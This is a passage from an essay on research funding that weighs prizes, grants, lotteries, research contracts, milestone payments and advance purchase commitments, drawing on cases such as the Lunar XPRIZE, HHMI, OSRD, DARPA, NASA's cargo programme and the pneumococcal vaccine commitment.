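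Each of these attempts had different funders. Donors covered most of SpaceIL's costs of about $100 million, and ispace raised money from investors. In the United States the main customer was NASA, which started buying deliveries to the Moon from private companies in the year the prize expired. It gave Astrobotic its first delivery contract in 2019, initially worth $79.5 million. Astrobotic won two more in June 2026, for landers due to fly by the end of 2028 (Astrobotic, 2026). The aerospace company Voyager Technologies has since bought Astrobotic and received another NASA contract, worth $298 million, according to Astrobotic. NASA reports that Astrobotic's next lander, Griffin-1, has passed its tests. It was due to launch in late 2026, according to Jspace News' *Griffin-1 and the Moon landers lined up to launch next* (2026).

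Astrobotic's founders set it up to compete for Google's prize, and it might not have existed otherwise. The company lasted because NASA became a customer. But NASA's money also supported Intuitive Machines and Firefly, which got further than Astrobotic without having entered, so the contest was not a necessary step towards a private landing. Other entrants had no such customer for long. TeamIndus, an Indian entrant, was to build a lander for an American company that won a $97 million NASA contract in 2019, but the company gave the contract back within months.

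In Marginal Revolution's *How has my thinking on prizes vs. grants evolved?*, the economist Tyler Cowen suggests that an unclaimed prize is not necessarily a failure, because it can be a way to find out that a goal is not worth accomplishing. This could be right when the prize is about as large as the value of the result. But Google's main prize for a Moon landing was much smaller than the cost of trying. SpaceIL spent about five times as much on a lander that crashed. NASA has since paid more for a single delivery than Google offered altogether, so at least one buyer thought the goal was worth more. The expired prize shows that $20 million was too little to get a private team to the Moon by 2018.

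In a review of research on prizes, Challenge Works says they often create most of their value through new networks, public attention and effects on policy, even if nobody achieves the technical goal. Challenge Works earns its income from running prizes, but it acknowledges that few studies have convincingly compared the results with what would have happened without the prize. Without that comparison, a sponsor can find some benefit in almost any contest.

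### Can a prize start a lasting field?

In a 2021 doctoral dissertation, Kristjan Sigurdson compared scientists who took part in DARPA's 2005 race with similar scientists who did not, a little over 1,600 people in all. Over the next ten years, the number of different co-authors participants had each year rose by 31 percent relative to the others. Participants were also more likely to publish with people from other disciplines. These findings support DARPA's claim that the races created a community.

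The race may not have caused all of the change. Scientists chose whether to enter, and those willing to spend a year building a car with mechanics and programmers may already have been more inclined to work with new people. Matching them with others who had similar publication records can't fully correct for this. An increase in co-authors also doesn't show that the research improved.

Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, studied recognition prizes on a much larger scale. They collected data on 405 prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked each prize to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers, which gave them 11,539 prizewinning topics. They then matched each topic with five others in the same discipline that had not won a prize but had grown at a statistically indistinguishable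 rate in each of the ten years before the award. They compared growth on six measures, including papers, citations and new researchers.

Jin and colleagues found that prizewinning topics began to outgrow the matched topics in the year after the prize. After ten years, the prizewinning topics were producing 40 percent more papers than the matched ones. They also had 33 percent more citations, 37 percent more new entrants and 55 percent more established researchers still publishing on the topic. About 60 percent of prizewinning topics outgrew their own matched group, so the average does not depend on a few extreme cases, but a large minority saw no such gain.

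These results count against the plausible worry that scientists will take a prize as a sign that the best work on a topic is over. They do not establish that the prize caused the growth, and Jin and colleagues describe the relationship as statistical rather than causal. Prize committees talk to experts, so they may recognise that a topic is about to grow quickly before its paper and citation counts show it.

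Later work by an overlapping group gives this doubt some support. In *The Innovative Distinctiveness of Prizewinners and their Networks*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared prizewinners with scientists who had matching publication and citation records. About five years before the award, the future winners' papers had begun to combine ideas in more unusual ways, so matching on output had missed a real difference between the two groups. If matching topics misses similar differences, some of the prizewinning topics would have grown faster even without the prize.

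One topic may also grow by drawing scientists away from others. More than half of the new entrants to prizewinning topics had published before, so they may have moved from other work. The study measures where scientists went but doesn't show whether science as a whole gained as a result.

The prize money is unlikely to explain the growth. Jin and colleagues found that citations grew only slightly more after awards with cash than after awards without it. *The Missing Nobels* (Agarwal, Angeli and Gaule, 2026) examined 99 of the most prestigious international prizes, which together pay out about $64 million a year. Of the 91 that include money, only four restrict how the winner spends it.

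Grants didn't surge after the awards either, at least in medicine, where the number stayed about the same across 2,853 topics funded by the US National Institutes of Health. The extra research still required salaries and laboratories, but most of the scientists who took up a prizewinning topic presumably already had both from universities and other funders. A vehicle engineer whose team had just lost a race, or a small company with an unfinished Moon lander, often had neither.

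## How grants keep a line of research going

Grants that let scientists take up new topics look like a poor bargain for the funder, which usually cannot get its money back if a researcher produces nothing. In *Designing Scientific Grants*, Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024) borrow a phrase to describe the danger that grantees may "take the money and run".

Grants have supported some lines of work for decades. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for studies of what causes one form of leukaemia. The drug company Novartis later used the findings to develop Gleevec, a very effective treatment. *Scientific Grant Funding* (Azoulay and Li, 2022) points out that much of this research took place before anyone had thought of the treatment, so no sponsor could have offered a prize for it.

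### Why researchers do work they have already been paid for

In Maurer and Scotchmer's model, a researcher who fails to deliver never gets another grant. The model shows how large grants must be for this threat to work. A researcher has λ ideas worth funding in an average year, so λ is 0.5 for someone who has one every two years. Carrying out an idea costs the researcher c, and the funder pays a grant of ρ for it. The researcher discounts future money at a yearly rate of r. If r is 0.1, $110 next year is worth $100 today.

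A researcher who does the work keeps ρ − c from each grant, or λ(ρ − c) in an average year. An income of $1 a year for ever, starting next year, is worth

1/(1 + r) + 1/(1 + r)² + 1/(1 + r)³ + … = 1/r

today, so all the future grants together are worth λ(ρ − c)/r. Someone who takes the money and does nothing saves c but loses those future grants. Doing the work is therefore the better choice if

c ≤ λ(ρ − c)/r.

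Multiplying both sides by r and collecting the terms in c gives c(λ + r) ≤ λρ, or

c ≤ λρ/(λ + r).

Suppose the work costs $100,000 and r is 0.1. A researcher who has an idea every two years will deliver if the grant is at least $120,000. Each grant of that size leaves $20,000 to spare, an average of $10,000 a year. That income is worth $100,000 today, the same amount the researcher could save by not doing the work. A researcher who has an idea only every ten years needs a grant of $200,000.

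The funder has to pay more than the work costs, because otherwise researchers would lose nothing by missing the next grant. But it doesn't need to know in advance who has the most ideas. If it offers $120,000, people with few ideas may take one grant and do nothing, but they will not get a second. The funder could raise the grant to $200,000 to get them to work too. But because it cannot tell the two groups apart, it would also pay an extra $80,000 per grant to people who would have worked for $120,000.

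The threat also depends on whether researchers who deliver can count on more money. If the funder supports only one good proposal in five, someone with an idea every two years will get a grant only every ten years, and the minimum rises from $120,000 to $200,000. Success rates this low are common. *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (Myers, 2024) reports that the NIH funded 21 percent of applications in 2020.

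Real researchers are also curious and want the respect of their colleagues, so many would do the work for less money than the model implies. The model is most useful for showing what weakens the financial incentive.

### Why it matters how long the funder will last

Maurer and Scotchmer assume that the funder will last forever, but their model is easy to extend to one that might close. Suppose the risk of closure is 30 percent a year, spread evenly over time, which gives the funder an expected life of a little over three years. Future grants then lose value at a rate of 0.3 a year on top of the ordinary discount rate, so r + 0.3 replaces r in the formula. The minimum grant rises from $120,000 to $180,000 for the researcher with an idea every two years, and from $200,000 to $500,000 for the researcher with an idea every ten years.

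The exact figures depend on when the funder might close. If it decides once a year, with a 30 percent chance of closing before it makes the next year's grants, the $180,000 becomes about $214,000. In either case, if researchers do not expect a funder to last, the funder has to pay more for the same work or supervise it more closely.

A short-lived funder can partly avoid this problem if other funders will look at the researcher's record. A researcher who wastes its grant then risks losing grants from the other funders as well. This works less well in a new field with few funders, such as AI safety.

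Short grants also make planning hard. In the early 1930s the Depression led the Rockefeller Foundation to replace its support for whole institutions with project grants, typically for three years. Alan Gregg, one of its senior officers, complained in 1937 that the uncertainty of short-term grants "makes a mockery of long-term planning".

### Long appointments that tolerate failure

A funder that drops everyone who fails will also drop people who worked hard on a difficult problem. Maurer and Scotchmer acknowledge that their argument has to change if honest researchers can fail. If half of all honest projects fail and a single failure permanently ends a researcher's funding, the minimum grant in the example doubles from $120,000 to $240,000 for someone with an idea every two years, because doing the work now protects future grants only half the time. Such a policy also gives researchers a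 strong reason to choose projects that are sure to produce something.

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute tries to give scientists more time and freedom than a standard NIH grant does. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) studied 73 biomedical scientists whom the Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995. Most appointments were for five years, and the Institute usually renewed them at least once. Investigators could abandon an idea that was not working. At each review they submitted only their five most notable papers, and anyone the Institute dropped received two more years of funding while looking for other support. A standard NIH grant lasted three to five years, paid for a defined project, and was difficult to renew without results.

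The Institute's first review was lenient in practice. The Institute dropped about 16 percent of investigators at that review and 28 percent of the rest at the second. Investigators who had published more papers, or more influential ones, were more likely to survive the second review, but their publication record made no clear difference at the first.

Azoulay and colleagues compared changes in the output of the Howard Hughes investigators with changes in the output of 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards and depended mainly on the NIH. They gave more weight to the scientists who most resembled the investigators in characteristics such as career age, earlier funding and highly cited papers.

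After their appointments, the Howard Hughes investigators published 39 percent more papers than the comparison group, including 55 percent more among the most cited 5 percent for their year and 97 percent more in the top 1 percent. They also published 35 percent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. This increase in failures suggests that the investigators took more risks, and would be harder to explain if the Institute had simply chosen rising stars. The groups' output began to diverge only after four or five years, so a funder that judged the programme after three would have seen no benefit.

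The Institute did not choose its investigators at random, and its selection panel may have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new. The investigators also had generous budgets, and they did not publish more papers per dollar than scientists funded by the NIH. The study is good evidence that the package of money, time and freedom leads to more exceptional work, but it can't fully separate their effects. Azoulay and colleagues also caution that the Institute accepts only scientists of exceptional promise, so a larger programme might not work as well.

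### What difference one grant makes

Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, studied the effect of getting an NIH grant, using applications for the agency's standard research grants between 1980 and 2000. The NIH scores applications and mostly funds those above a line set by its budget, so applicants just above the line should be similar to those just below it. The agency sometimes makes exceptions, so they based their estimate on how much the chance of funding rises at the line. They found that a grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of about 7 percent.

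Many applicants who narrowly missed a grant probably found money elsewhere and carried on, so $1.7 million is not the cost of a paper. The comparison is also weak evidence about applicants far above the funding cutoff, whose work may have benefited more.

Grants made much more difference in the former Soviet Union, where government support for science had almost disappeared. In the early 1990s the financier George Soros funded grants for more than 28,000 scientists there. Azoulay and Li cite research finding that the grants more than doubled publications among scientists on the margin of getting one and led some to stay in science. A grant therefore seems to matter much more to a scientist with no alternative than to an established one with many possible funders.

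Sustained funding can also help to build a field. In 1958 the NIH set up a genetics review panel, which judged proposals but also organised conferences and published volumes on research methods. Over the next twenty years the number of applications in the field rose roughly tenfold. Genetics was advancing quickly anyway, so the panel doesn't explain all of the increase.

### The time that proposals take

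Grant applicants must write proposals, and most get no funding. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) cites a survey in which academics at top US universities spent 19 percent of their available research time on grant proposals.

In Gross and Bergstrom's model, each scientist has a project of some value to science and decides how much research to give up to write a strong proposal. Better projects are easier to write up well. If reviewers rank the proposals perfectly, applicants will raise the standard until it is no longer worthwhile for the scientist with the best unfunded project to meet it. When there are only a few grants, that project is nearly as good as the winning ones, so the winners have to give up research worth almost as much as the research the grants make possible.

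Gross and Bergstrom illustrate this with projects valued from 25 to 100, with low values the most common. For these projects and perfect reviewers, their formulas give the following results for each grant awarded.

| Share of applicants funded | Average value of a funded project | Value of research lost to proposals | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 66 | 38 | 28 |
| 15% | 81 | 63 | 18 |
| 1% | 95 | 90 | 5 |

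The values are illustrative and do not come from data. Reviewers' mistakes reduce the loss in very selective programmes, because polishing a strong proposal then does less to improve its chances. The loss grows if universities promote people for winning grants, and applicants may then give up more research than the grants add.

Two attempts to reduce the work of applying support the model. Both introduced shorter forms, which did not change how much applicants wanted the money. In 2012 two divisions of the US National Science Foundation replaced their twice-yearly competition with an annual one that began with a short preliminary proposal. Applicants' total workload hardly changed, and the Foundation later abandoned the system. In 2014 Australia's main medical research funder halved the length of one of its application forms, and researchers spent more time on their proposals than before.

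Increasing the budget may not make grants much easier to get. When the US government temporarily increased research funding in 2009, applications rose by more than the budget, and the success rate fell.

Myers doubts that so much of this time is wasted. He analysed a survey of 2,640 US professors, who expected to spend about seven hours a week on average raising money. Those who planned to spend more time fundraising did not plan to spend significantly less on research, after he adjusted for their expected funding and many other differences. Teaching and administration reduced research time by more. Writing a proposal often involves planning and preliminary experiments. In another survey Myers cites, applicants for US federal grants said 38 percent of their preparation time contributed directly to their scholarship.

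These professors were forecasting how they would spend their own time, and only about 3 percent of those invited completed the full survey. People with exciting ideas might also spend more time on both fundraising and research, which Myers could only partly correct for. Gross and Bergstrom already assume that applicants recover a third of their effort through better ideas, but in their model this does not reduce the loss, because applicants respond by putting more work into their proposals. The loss shrinks only if that work benefits science more than it benefits the applicant. Myers thinks this is plausible, since scientists receive only a small part of the value of their discoveries.

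### Cautious panels and favoured insiders

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to support three projects. The reviewers liked two, but they thought the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, was almost certain to fail and advised him to drop it. Capecchi spent nearly all his effort on it anyway, which he could do because nobody enforced the plan in his proposal. By 1984 the method was working. When he applied for renewal, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel prize for the work in 2007.

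Capecchi later wrote that his NIH funding would have ended if he had not had good results in time. His story is well known because he succeeded, so it doesn't show how often scientists ignored similar advice and failed. But Azoulay and Li cite other evidence that review panels sometimes reject the most novel proposals. Howard Hughes investigators also received worse scores than the comparison group when they applied to the NIH. Panels may have disliked their riskier ideas, or the investigators may have taken less care over their applications because they had other funding.

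Panels are also poor at choosing among strong proposals. In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) examined 102,740 funded grants with scores in the top 20 percent and found that the scores did little to distinguish the more productive grants from the less productive. An earlier analysis of the same data had found that grants with better scores tended to produce more cited work. Both findings can be true, because a weak average relationship may help little in choosing between two particular proposals.

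The same people often win grants repeatedly, as happened at the British Association in the nineteenth century. One legitimate reason, suggested by Maurer and Scotchmer's model, is that funders learn whom to trust by seeing who delivers, and newcomers have no record. Other reasons are harder to defend. Azoulay and Li mention complaints that grants reward skill at writing proposals, and evidence that women and some minority applicants do less well on average. Carnehl and colleagues add that reviewers have an incentive to score proposals in their own field highly, so that the field wins a larger share of the budget.

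### Deciding when to stop

The threat of refusing the next grant discourages idleness. It does not help a funder end a hopeless line of research, because researchers can work hard on one and still publish regularly.

Funders can't easily tell when to stop, because most long shots fail even when they are worth funding. In an example adapted from Azoulay and Li, a funder spends $1 million on each of 200,000 independent projects, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a cure for cancer. Many people would think it worthwhile to spend the $200 billion for an 86 percent chance of at least one cure, even though almost every project would fail.

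Fusion research shows how long this uncertainty can last. Fusion releases energy by joining light atoms, and a fusion power station could run on a form of hydrogen found in sea water. Maurer and Scotchmer count at least twenty approaches, and scientists understood nearly all of them by 1952. For about 25 years, the United States spent between $100 million and $500 million a year on fusion research, in constant dollars. By 2003, no approach had achieved its goals, but experiments had not definitively ruled any out.

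Maurer and Scotchmer see fusion as an argument for public funding. In the 1960s, Soviet scientists had promising results with the tokamak, a machine that uses magnets to hold hot gas in a ring. Private competitors might have kept such results secret, but other countries learned of them and moved their money to tokamaks. By 1972 they had completed or started at least seventeen. The shift to tokamaks also concentrated money on one approach. In 1986 tokamak supporters proposed a commercial-scale reactor costing $10 billion, and the United States briefly left the project in 1998, when critics wanted to spend more on alternatives and basic science.

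A funder with a strict fifty-year limit would have ended all support for fusion research in 2003, which could have been a mistake. In December 2022 a US laboratory used lasers to produce more fusion energy than the laser light had delivered to the fuel, although running the lasers took far more energy than the fusion produced. The result was still a long way from a power station, and it does not prove that the earlier spending was worthwhile.

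Alzheimer's research has had a similar problem. For many years the NIH concentrated its Alzheimer's funding on the hypothesis that clumps of a protein fragment called beta-amyloid cause the disease. By 2022 drugs based on it had failed repeatedly, and Azoulay and Li argued for a deliberate effort to explore alternatives. US regulators have since approved two drugs that remove amyloid and modestly slow the disease. These approvals show that the hypothesis could lead to treatments, but not that it deserved so much of the money.

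Funders can limit the cost of bad ideas by starting with small grants. In the early 2000s, NASA's Institute for Advanced Concepts gave up to $75,000 to explore an idea for space propulsion, and up to $500,000 more to test it if it looked promising. Even so, critics said that one of the ideas it funded contradicted the known laws of physics.

### Lotteries and funding by track record

In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the weak proposals and the funder chooses at random among the rest. Applicants have less reason to polish a proposal that is already good enough, and reviewers don't have to make fine distinctions between strong ones. Supporters also hope that unusual ideas and less well-connected applicants will have a better chance.

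In the worked example from Gross and Bergstrom's model, the funder can support 15 percent of applicants. If it draws them at random from the best 45 percent, the average value of a funded project falls from 81 to 66, but the research lost to writing proposals falls from 63 to 38 per grant. The net gain therefore rises from 18 to 28.

That calculation assumes that the same people apply with the same projects. Carnehl and colleagues explain that less precise selection encourages weaker applicants by improving their chances. They also describe a model in which applicants can improve their projects before applying. A strict threshold then works better than a lottery because it gives applicants a stronger reason to do so. Lotteries are more useful when careful review is expensive and no proposal stands out.

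The British Academy adopted a partial lottery for its small research grants, partly to reduce assessors' workload. Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial* reports that applications rose from about 600 to more than 1,100 in a later round, and that around 60 percent passed the quality check each time. Assessors now make simpler decisions but read many more proposals. The additional applicants could include both weaker ones and good ones who had previously thought they had no chance. The Research on Research Institute's *Funding high-risk research* describes a similar scheme at Austria's national science fund, which has used a partial lottery with anonymous applications for high-risk projects since 2019.

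A lottery also lets researchers measure the effect of funding fairly, because only chance separates the winners from the losers. New Zealand's Health Research Council began using one in 2013. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues followed 88 of its shortlisted applicants for an average of 3.8 years. Philip Clarke, one of the researchers, told HERC, a health economics centre at Oxford, that the results were inconclusive on whether funding affected later output. With so few people, the trial could easily have missed a worthwhile effect. It also compared having a grant with not having one, so it could not show whether a lottery chooses better projects than a panel.

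Another alternative is to fund scientists based on their past work. Senior scientists in the NIH's own laboratories do not apply for grants, and outside boards review their performance about every four years, according to *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants*. Gross and Bergstrom like this approach because scientists compete by doing research instead of describing it. Such funding resembles a recognition prize that the winner has to spend on more research.

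Funding by track record can make it even harder for newcomers to get started, and scientists may aim for whatever measure of success the funder uses. The Howard Hughes programme is encouraging evidence for this approach, but it did not have to find or support complete beginners, because other funders had paid for the work that made its scientists eligible. Its selection panel looked for scientists who had already produced important work independently, and treated NIH grants as a sign that they could manage a laboratory.

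## Contracts, milestone payments and promises to buy

Grant-givers respond to poor work mainly by refusing the next application, but a funder that uses research contracts can act earlier. It picks the problem and the team, follows the work as it happens, and can stop paying when the results disappoint. These powers help only if someone working for the funder understands the research well enough to use them.

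### The American wartime research office

In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution of Washington, persuaded President Roosevelt to let a small committee of scientists pay for military research. A year later the committee became part of a new agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) reports that the agency spent more than $536 million, or over $9 billion in 2022 money. Before the war, the federal government had paid for very little outside research except in agriculture.

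A contractor working for OSRD agreed to investigate a stated problem and report its findings by a certain date, but chose its own methods. The historian Daniel Fox called these agreements "part contract and part grant". OSRD supervised the work much more closely than most grant-makers do, however. Contracts ran for short periods, such as six months, and contractors understood that the agency would extend them if the work was going well. OSRD reimbursed overheads as well as direct costs, so contractors did not need to find capital.

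OSRD could pay for several approaches to a problem and then drop the weaker ones. In 1942 there were five possible ways to make the material for an atomic bomb, and nobody knew which would work on a large scale, so OSRD paid for all five. Within about a year, two of them, centrifuges and heavy-water reactors, had proved not worth continuing, and the Army took over the other three. A prize sponsor can't assign entrants to different methods.

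OSRD took a similar approach to penicillin. It organised research on making the drug synthetically while also encouraging companies to grow it from mould. Production from mould rose from 425 million units in December 1943 to nearly 650 billion in June 1945, and the synthetic programme closed. However, some companies were reportedly slow to build plants for growing mould because a synthetic drug might have made the plants worthless.

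Once a device worked in the laboratory, OSRD also found manufacturers to make test batches and sent scientists to the front to help soldiers use the equipment.

Much of this would be hard to repeat in peacetime. OSRD had an almost unlimited budget, and scientists with friends and relatives at war were willing to abandon their own research. OSRD also put speed ahead of spreading the money fairly, and contractors in ten states received about 90 percent of its spending.

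### What the wartime contracts left behind

In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) studied what happened after the war in the places where OSRD had spent its money. They divided American patents into clusters, each covering one type of technology in one county, and measured the share of each cluster's patents from 1941 to 1948 that came from OSRD research. Clusters with larger and smaller shares had followed similar trends before the war. A cluster with twice the OSRD share of another had about 20 percent more patenting by 1960, relative to its prewar level, and 30 percent more by 1970.

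Middlesex County in Massachusetts, where the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed radar for OSRD, is an extreme case. Its patenting in communications and computing rose nearly thirtyfold during the war and fell back when the war ended. By 1965 it was more than ten times its pre-war level.

Patenting grew even among companies and inventors who had taken no part in the war work. Federal research money after 1945 helped, but does not seem to have been necessary for this growth. Gross and Sampat think the contracts brought enough skilled people and firms to one place for the growth to sustain itself. If they are right, a few years of very large contracts can sometimes start a field that can later continue without the original funder.

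The estimates measure the gap between clusters, so they overstate the national gain if engineers moved from one county to another. American patenting did pull ahead of foreign patenting in the technologies OSRD had funded, which suggests that the country as a whole gained something. But the study can't show that contracts did more than grants would have, since no similar places received the same amount of money in grants.

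### Programme managers who can change their minds

DARPA, which later ran the driverless vehicle races, gives much of this power to individual programme managers. In 2018 about 100 of them oversaw roughly $3 billion a year, according to *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018). They come from universities, companies and other parts of government, and usually stay for three to five years. Each designs a programme around a technical goal and selects the teams, without having to follow outside reviewers' scores.

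Managers often pay for several approaches at once to find out which are promising. They may also hold regular meetings where the teams share what they have learned, according to *The DARPA Model*, a book about the agency.

All DARPA teams report their progress every quarter, but how strictly the agency responds has varied. In the 1960s and 1990s, managers tended to fund good people and leave them alone. Two directors, George Heilmeier in the 1970s and Tony Tether in the 2000s, were stricter and required projects to pass "go/no-go" reviews to continue.

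The best data come from ARPA-E, an agency that the US Department of Energy modelled on DARPA. One of its programmes might give ten teams $3 million each. Between 2009 and 2015, about half the projects it chose would have been rejected if it had ranked applications by their average review score. Its managers could take risks on such projects partly because they could stop any that went badly. By law, they must recommend ending projects that fall short of expectations, as the National Academies noted in a review of the agency.

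ARPA-E's managers often used this power to change projects' budgets and especially their timetables, according to *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020), which analysed the agency's internal records. They reacted more to bad results than to good ones. Projects they had cut back produced less in the short term than projects that ended up a similar size without cuts. This suggests that managers generally cut weaker projects, although the disruption of a cut could also have reduced a team's output.

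There is less evidence about DARPA itself, because very few outside researchers have had access to its records. Its reputation depends heavily on a few famous successes, such as the internet, and nobody knows how many failures to expect from an agency that deliberately chooses projects unlikely to succeed. Azoulay and colleagues argue that the model suits young technologies with measurable goals and plenty of room to improve. They think it is a poor fit for basic science, where a manager would struggle to tell whether a project was on course.

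### When a contract is better than a prize

Wright (1983), in *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, compared patents, prizes and research contracts, and concluded that the best choice depends on what researchers know that the funder does not. According to Williams's summary, prizes and contracts are better than patents if both sides know what a project will cost and what it is worth. A patent holder pays for research by charging users a high price, which works like a steep tax on a small group and stops some people from using the invention. A government can pay for a prize or contract with a much lower tax on everyone.

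When only the researchers know a project's costs and benefits, and the funder has to set its terms before learning them, patents may be better. Companies then have a reason to drop projects they know are not worth the money, and the government does not have to identify those projects.

Similar reasoning helps with the choice between a contract and a prize. In the earlier example of a $10 million prize for a result worth $10 million, eight teams entered when four would have been best. A funder using contracts could hire four teams for $4 million, but it would have to know that four was the right number, choose the right four, and make sure they worked hard.

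*Push or pull*, the theoretical model of grants and prizes from the first section, gives a similar answer. In an earlier version, the funder should use only a grant if it can't see the researcher's ability but can see all the work, because a prize would pay the most able researchers more than they need. If the funder can see ability but not effort, a prize is usually best. If it can see neither, as is usually the case in practice, the best choice can be a mixture of grant and prize.

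Brennan, Macauley and Whitefoot (2011) argue in *Prizes or Patents for Technology Procurement* that buyers should take on a larger share of the risk when research is riskier, either by covering costs in advance or by committing to pay for a success.

### Using the next contract as the reward

A new idea is often worth nothing until somebody builds it, and the inventor may not be the cheapest builder. Che, Iossa and Rey (2020), in *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*, show that a buyer who can see what each company's costs would be should give the inventor a cash prize and then hire whichever company can do the job for least. If companies know their own costs and the buyer does not, the buyer should reward the inventor mainly with a better chance of winning the follow-on contract.

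Slightly favouring the inventor costs the buyer very little, because it changes the winner only when the inventor and a rival have similar costs. The buyer has to leave the winning company some profit anyway, and a better chance of earning that profit gives the inventor a reason to work harder on the idea. Prize money, by contrast, costs the buyer its full amount.

The rule sets two thresholds for the value of the inventor's idea. If the value is below the lower threshold, the buyer makes it harder for the inventor to win the contract, because a poor idea is a sign of low effort. Above that threshold, the buyer favours the inventor, more strongly as the value rises. The buyer adds a cash prize only if the value exceeds the higher threshold.

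Suppose one inventor faces one rival, and the idea's value and each company's costs can be anything up to $10 million. Scaling up an example from the paper puts the lower threshold at $5 million and the higher one at about $9.2 million. If the rival could build the project for $1 million, the inventor would win the contract in the following cases.

| Value of the idea | The inventor wins if its cost is below | Cash prize? |
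|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $0.74 million | No |
| $7 million | $1.32 million | No |
| $9.5 million | $2 million | Yes |

This rule assumes that the buyer can measure the idea's value well enough to write it into a contract, as it might with the speed of a medical test. Che and colleagues find that a buyer that can't do this should still favour the inventor whenever it goes ahead with the project, but should never put the inventor at a disadvantage.

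Some governments already do something similar. When a company proposes a project without being asked, Chile and South Korea give it extra points in the later tender for that project, and South Korea appears to adjust the points to the project's value. This approach is of little use when nobody will need to build or supply anything afterwards, as with a mathematical proof.

### NASA's cargo programme

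The prospect of a follow-on contract doesn't help a company that runs out of money before it can win one. NASA dealt with this problem in 2006 by setting aside about $500 million to help companies develop their own spacecraft to carry cargo to the International Space Station after the space shuttle retired. It chose two companies, offering SpaceX $278 million and Rocketplane Kistler $207 million.

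NASA paid a fixed sum each time a company reached a milestone, such as completing a design review, testing an engine or flying a demonstration mission. Unlike the advances to John Harrison, these payments followed a schedule that both sides agreed at the start. The companies had to pay any extra costs themselves, and some milestones required them to raise private money.

Rocketplane Kistler failed to raise enough money, and NASA ended the agreement in 2007 after paying it about $32 million, or 15 percent of the sum on offer. In 2008 the agency used the leftover money to fund a $170 million agreement with Orbital Sciences. It later added more milestones, and by the end SpaceX had received about $396 million and Orbital about $288 million.

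The result in *Push or pull* about matching grants helps explain why NASA wanted the companies to invest. If a funder can't tell which teams are capable, it can offer larger grants to those that put in more of their own money. Weak teams will be less willing to accept, because they know they are less likely to succeed. But a good team without wealthy backers may also have to stay out.

In December 2008 NASA held a separate competition for the actual deliveries. SpaceX won a $1.6 billion contract for twelve flights, and Orbital won a $1.9 billion contract for eight. The contracts gave the companies' investors good reason to expect a return before either company had flown its cargo spacecraft. SpaceX's Dragon reached the station in May 2012, and Orbital's Cygnus followed in September 2013. Orbital lost a cargo flight in 2014 and SpaceX lost one in 2015, but NASA could keep supplying the station,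 partly because it had more than one supplier.

The programme seems to have been cheap. NASA estimated in 2011 that developing SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket by NASA's usual methods would have cost about $4 billion, while SpaceX reported spending roughly $300 million. The exact saving is uncertain because the $4 billion comes from a cost model, but only a very large error in that figure would change the conclusion.

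NASA's programme gave companies both capital and a customer, while Google's Moon contest gave its entrants little capital and no customer. NASA also had advantages that many funders lack. It knew exactly what it wanted delivered and where, its engineers could judge the milestones, and the companies could sell launches to other customers.

### A promise to buy vaccines

Pneumococcal bacteria cause pneumonia and meningitis, and in the 2000s they killed hundreds of thousands of young children a year, mostly in poor countries. Vaccine companies had little reason to build factories for customers who could pay so little. They also had reason to fear that once they had built a factory, governments and aid agencies would bargain the price down until it barely covered the cost of making each dose.

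In June 2009, several governments and the Gates Foundation launched a $1.5 billion advance market commitment for vaccines. In the general design Williams describes, sponsors add a subsidy to the price of each dose, up to a maximum number of doses, but only if the vaccine meets a technical specification and poor countries ask for it. In return, the company must accept a limit on the price it charges later.

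For the pneumococcal vaccine, companies agreed to supply doses for ten years at no more than $3.50 each. They received another $3.50 per dose from the fund until their share of it ran out. The fund aimed for 200 million doses a year, so a company that promised 30 million a year was entitled to 15 percent of the money, or $225 million. That would subsidise about 64 million doses, just over two years of its promised supply. GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer each signed an agreement on these terms in 2010.

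Critics such as Médecins Sans Frontières argued that the money subsidised two large companies for vaccines they had already developed to sell in rich countries. They were right about the timing. An earlier version of Pfizer's vaccine had been on sale in the United States since 2000, and European regulators approved GlaxoSmithKline's a few months before the commitment began, so the $1.5 billion can't have done much to speed up the development of either.

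Supporters reply that the commitment was meant to increase supply. Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder, economists who helped develop the idea, compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. In 2020 they reported that coverage in poor countries caught up with the rest of the world about five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. They acknowledged that this does not prove the commitment was responsible, since the two vaccines differed in other ways. The comparison is reasonable evidence that the promise helped get an existing vaccine to more children sooner, but it provides little evidence about whether such a promise could produce a new one.

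A third supplier, the Serum Institute of India, received international approval for its vaccine at the end of 2019 and offered it for about $2 a dose. The prospect of sales under the commitment may have encouraged the company, but the Gates Foundation had also helped pay to develop the vaccine. Anyone who makes a similar promise to buy AI safety tools may also need to ask who will pay to develop them.

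Making payment depend on sales protects the sponsor from buying something nobody wants. In 1992 a group of American electricity companies offered $30 million for a more efficient refrigerator, most of it dependent on sales. Whirlpool met the technical specification in 1993 but had not sold the required 250,000 refrigerators by 1997, so it never received the prize. Many people blamed the refrigerator's high price. The vaccine's sponsors avoided that problem with a subsidy and a price limit, which made the vaccine affordable to its buyers.

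### Letting companies choose the topic

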